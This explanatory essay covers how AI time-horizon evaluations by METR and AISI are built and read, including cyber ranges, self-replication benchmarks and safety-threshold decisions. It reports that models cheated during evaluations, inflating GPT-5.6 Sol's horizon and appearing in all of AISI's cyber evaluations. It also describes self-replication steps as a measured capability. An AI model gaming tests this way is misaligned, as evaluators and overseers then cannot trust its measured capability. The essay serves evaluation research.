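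Changing the suite can also change the trend. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while its estimate for a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Random variation between runs contributed to these changes, but METR thinks the new tasks probably also have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

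The mix changes even more in Peters's *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025), a personal project that applied METR's method to five sets of tasks:

| Source | Tasks | Human time | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 200 | 1 to 30 seconds | Recall or complete a terminal command |
| NL2Bash | 162 | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | Turn a request into a command |
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | Solve a beginners' capture-the-flag challenge |
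| NYU CTF | 50 | 2 minutes to 6 hours | Solve a university competition challenge |
| Cybench | 40 | 2 minutes to 25 hours | Solve an international competition challenge |

Tasks at one end of a curve through all five sets involve writing commands, while those at the other end involve breaking into programs. The scoring also changes, from grading by an AI model in the first two sets to finding a hidden flag in the other three. The human time for Cybench is mostly how long the first team took to solve the challenge in competition. Peters estimated the times for the other sets, largely with AI help.

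A model could make up to 25 tool calls on each Cybench challenge, whether the challenge took people two minutes or 25 hours to solve. Some failures on the longest tasks may therefore come from this limit.

The best models Peters tested, from mid-2025, had a 50% horizon of six minutes, about a tenth of METR's figure for software. Peters suggests that part of the gap comes from using elite teams' times as the human baseline. Ordinary professionals would take longer, so using their times would lengthen the horizon for the same models.

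Time horizons also differ between fields. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) says they are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. If a suite took its short tasks from software and its long ones from visual computer use, success would fall sharply as tasks got longer because of the change of field. Reweighting by kind of task can correct this only if each kind occurs at every length.

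### Running out of long tasks

METR's January suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none over 30 hours, so there is little data to show where a strong model's success rate falls below 50%. The estimated 50% horizon therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it never failed a task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. Failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallow, and without them it drops faster and crosses 50% sooner.

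The human times are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of single timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably too long, because an overestimated time can put a task among the longest. Correcting for this might lower the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

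When there are so few long tasks, the scoring rules can also determine the result. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating count as failures, and at over 270 hours if they count as successes. The higher figure is far beyond the range that METR considers reliable. AISI has had the same problem, and said in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

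AISI calculates time horizons for cyber tasks at 80% success, using tasks that mostly test a particular skill, such as web exploitation. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since done better than either trend predicted.

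The suite's tasks are now too short for these models. Only six take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI says that without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. With the limit, the horizon partly measures how efficiently a model uses tokens. Longer tasks probably need more tokens, so the limit is likely to reduce success most on those tasks.

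### Critics and defenders of the trend

*How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained the time horizons of the leading models of 2025. The topics of these tasks are public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to. One reply is that the case for exponential growth also rests on six years of earlier results and on similar trends in other datasets.

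This is a good defence of the claim that models are improving quickly, but a weaker one of any particular horizon, because the datasets may have the same fault. For example, Peters found a doubling time of about five months, but the mix of tasks changed along the whole time axis.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam criticises benchmarks for favouring clear-cut tasks that a program can score, and cites data from OpenAI and Google as evidence that models manage much shorter tasks in real research. The length of task that models could handle at 80% success in OpenAI's own work also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

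METR largely accepts the point about the tasks, describing them as much "cleaner" than real work. It has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. Its November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes tasks that require more judgement. Newsroom America reports that one task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

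Adding open-ended tasks makes the suite more realistic, but it could also distort the measured effect of task length. If most of the open-ended tasks are long and most of the short tasks have a clear right answer, models may do worse on long tasks because those need more judgement. Plotting separate curves for the two kinds of task would show whether length itself affects performance.

### Component steps and whole sequences

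Evaluators can also test the parts of a long process separately. A full cyber operation can take an expert weeks or months, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, and each step is a separate task.

In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest single tasks but completed The Last Ones, a 32-step range, in only 3 of 10 attempts. As with GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's scenarios, compounding failures alone could explain the gap, since a success rate of about 96% per step gives 30% over 32 steps. The single tasks aren't the steps of the range either, so neither result can predict the other exactly.

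The same question arises in evaluations of self-replication, where a model might have to obtain a computer, copy itself there and keep the copy running. AISI's RepliBench measures abilities of this kind. Suppose that a process has four parts and a model succeeds at each in 20% of attempts:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| A given part succeeds at least once in ten attempts | 89% |
| All four parts succeed in one uninterrupted run | 0.16% |
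| All four succeed, with up to ten attempts at each | 63% |

A benchmark that counts the best of ten attempts would make this model look capable of every component. How dangerous the model would be depends on whether it could save its progress and try again. In laboratory biology, retries may be slow and expensive, because a mistake can ruin a sample days before anyone notices. Evaluators should therefore report component and whole-sequence success rates under the same budget and retry rule.

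### When a result decides a safety threshold

Some developers promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set level of dangerous capability. If an evaluator misses a model that has crossed this threshold, attackers may gain access to a dangerous model. Wrongly reporting that a model has crossed it delays a useful product and, in cybersecurity, keeps a strong tool from defenders.

Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, given all the evidence. Treating it as having crossed has the lower expected cost when:

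```
p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)
```

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add the safeguards whenever p is above 5%. Ten failures on a long range will rarely be enough on their own to bring p below that threshold, because they still allow a true success rate of up to 26%. A miss is even worse with open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw them after release.

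Low success rates can matter too. According to AISI, a 100-million-token attempt with Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85. An attacker whose model succeeds 10% of the time could make ten attempts for about $850 and have a 65% chance of at least one success, if nobody notices the failures.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appears to have been crossed already.

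If a threshold were set at exactly twice the earlier pace, a developer that waits for proof of a doubling would not act on this estimate, but one that acts unless it can rule out a doubling would. METR warns that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement.

The wording of a finding should make clear which of these questions the evidence answers:

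| Evidence | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| The model completed a fixed range in 3 of 10 attempts | "It can carry out this attack on this undefended network with this budget" |
| It failed all 10 attempts | "It did not complete this range with this budget, and its true success rate could be as high as 26%" |
| Its 50% horizon is 3 hours, with many tasks on either side | "We expect it to succeed about half the time on 3-hour tasks like those in our suite" |
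| It solved nearly every long task in the suite | "Our tasks are too short to measure its horizon" |
| It did well on every component, but nobody ran the whole sequence | "It can do these parts separately" |
| It kept failing a component that every known route requires | "We found no way to get it past this step" |

One genuine completion is enough to show that a model can do a task. To conclude that it can't, evaluators have to show that they gave it good tools, clear prompts and enough tokens, and that no other route through the task avoids the step it failed.
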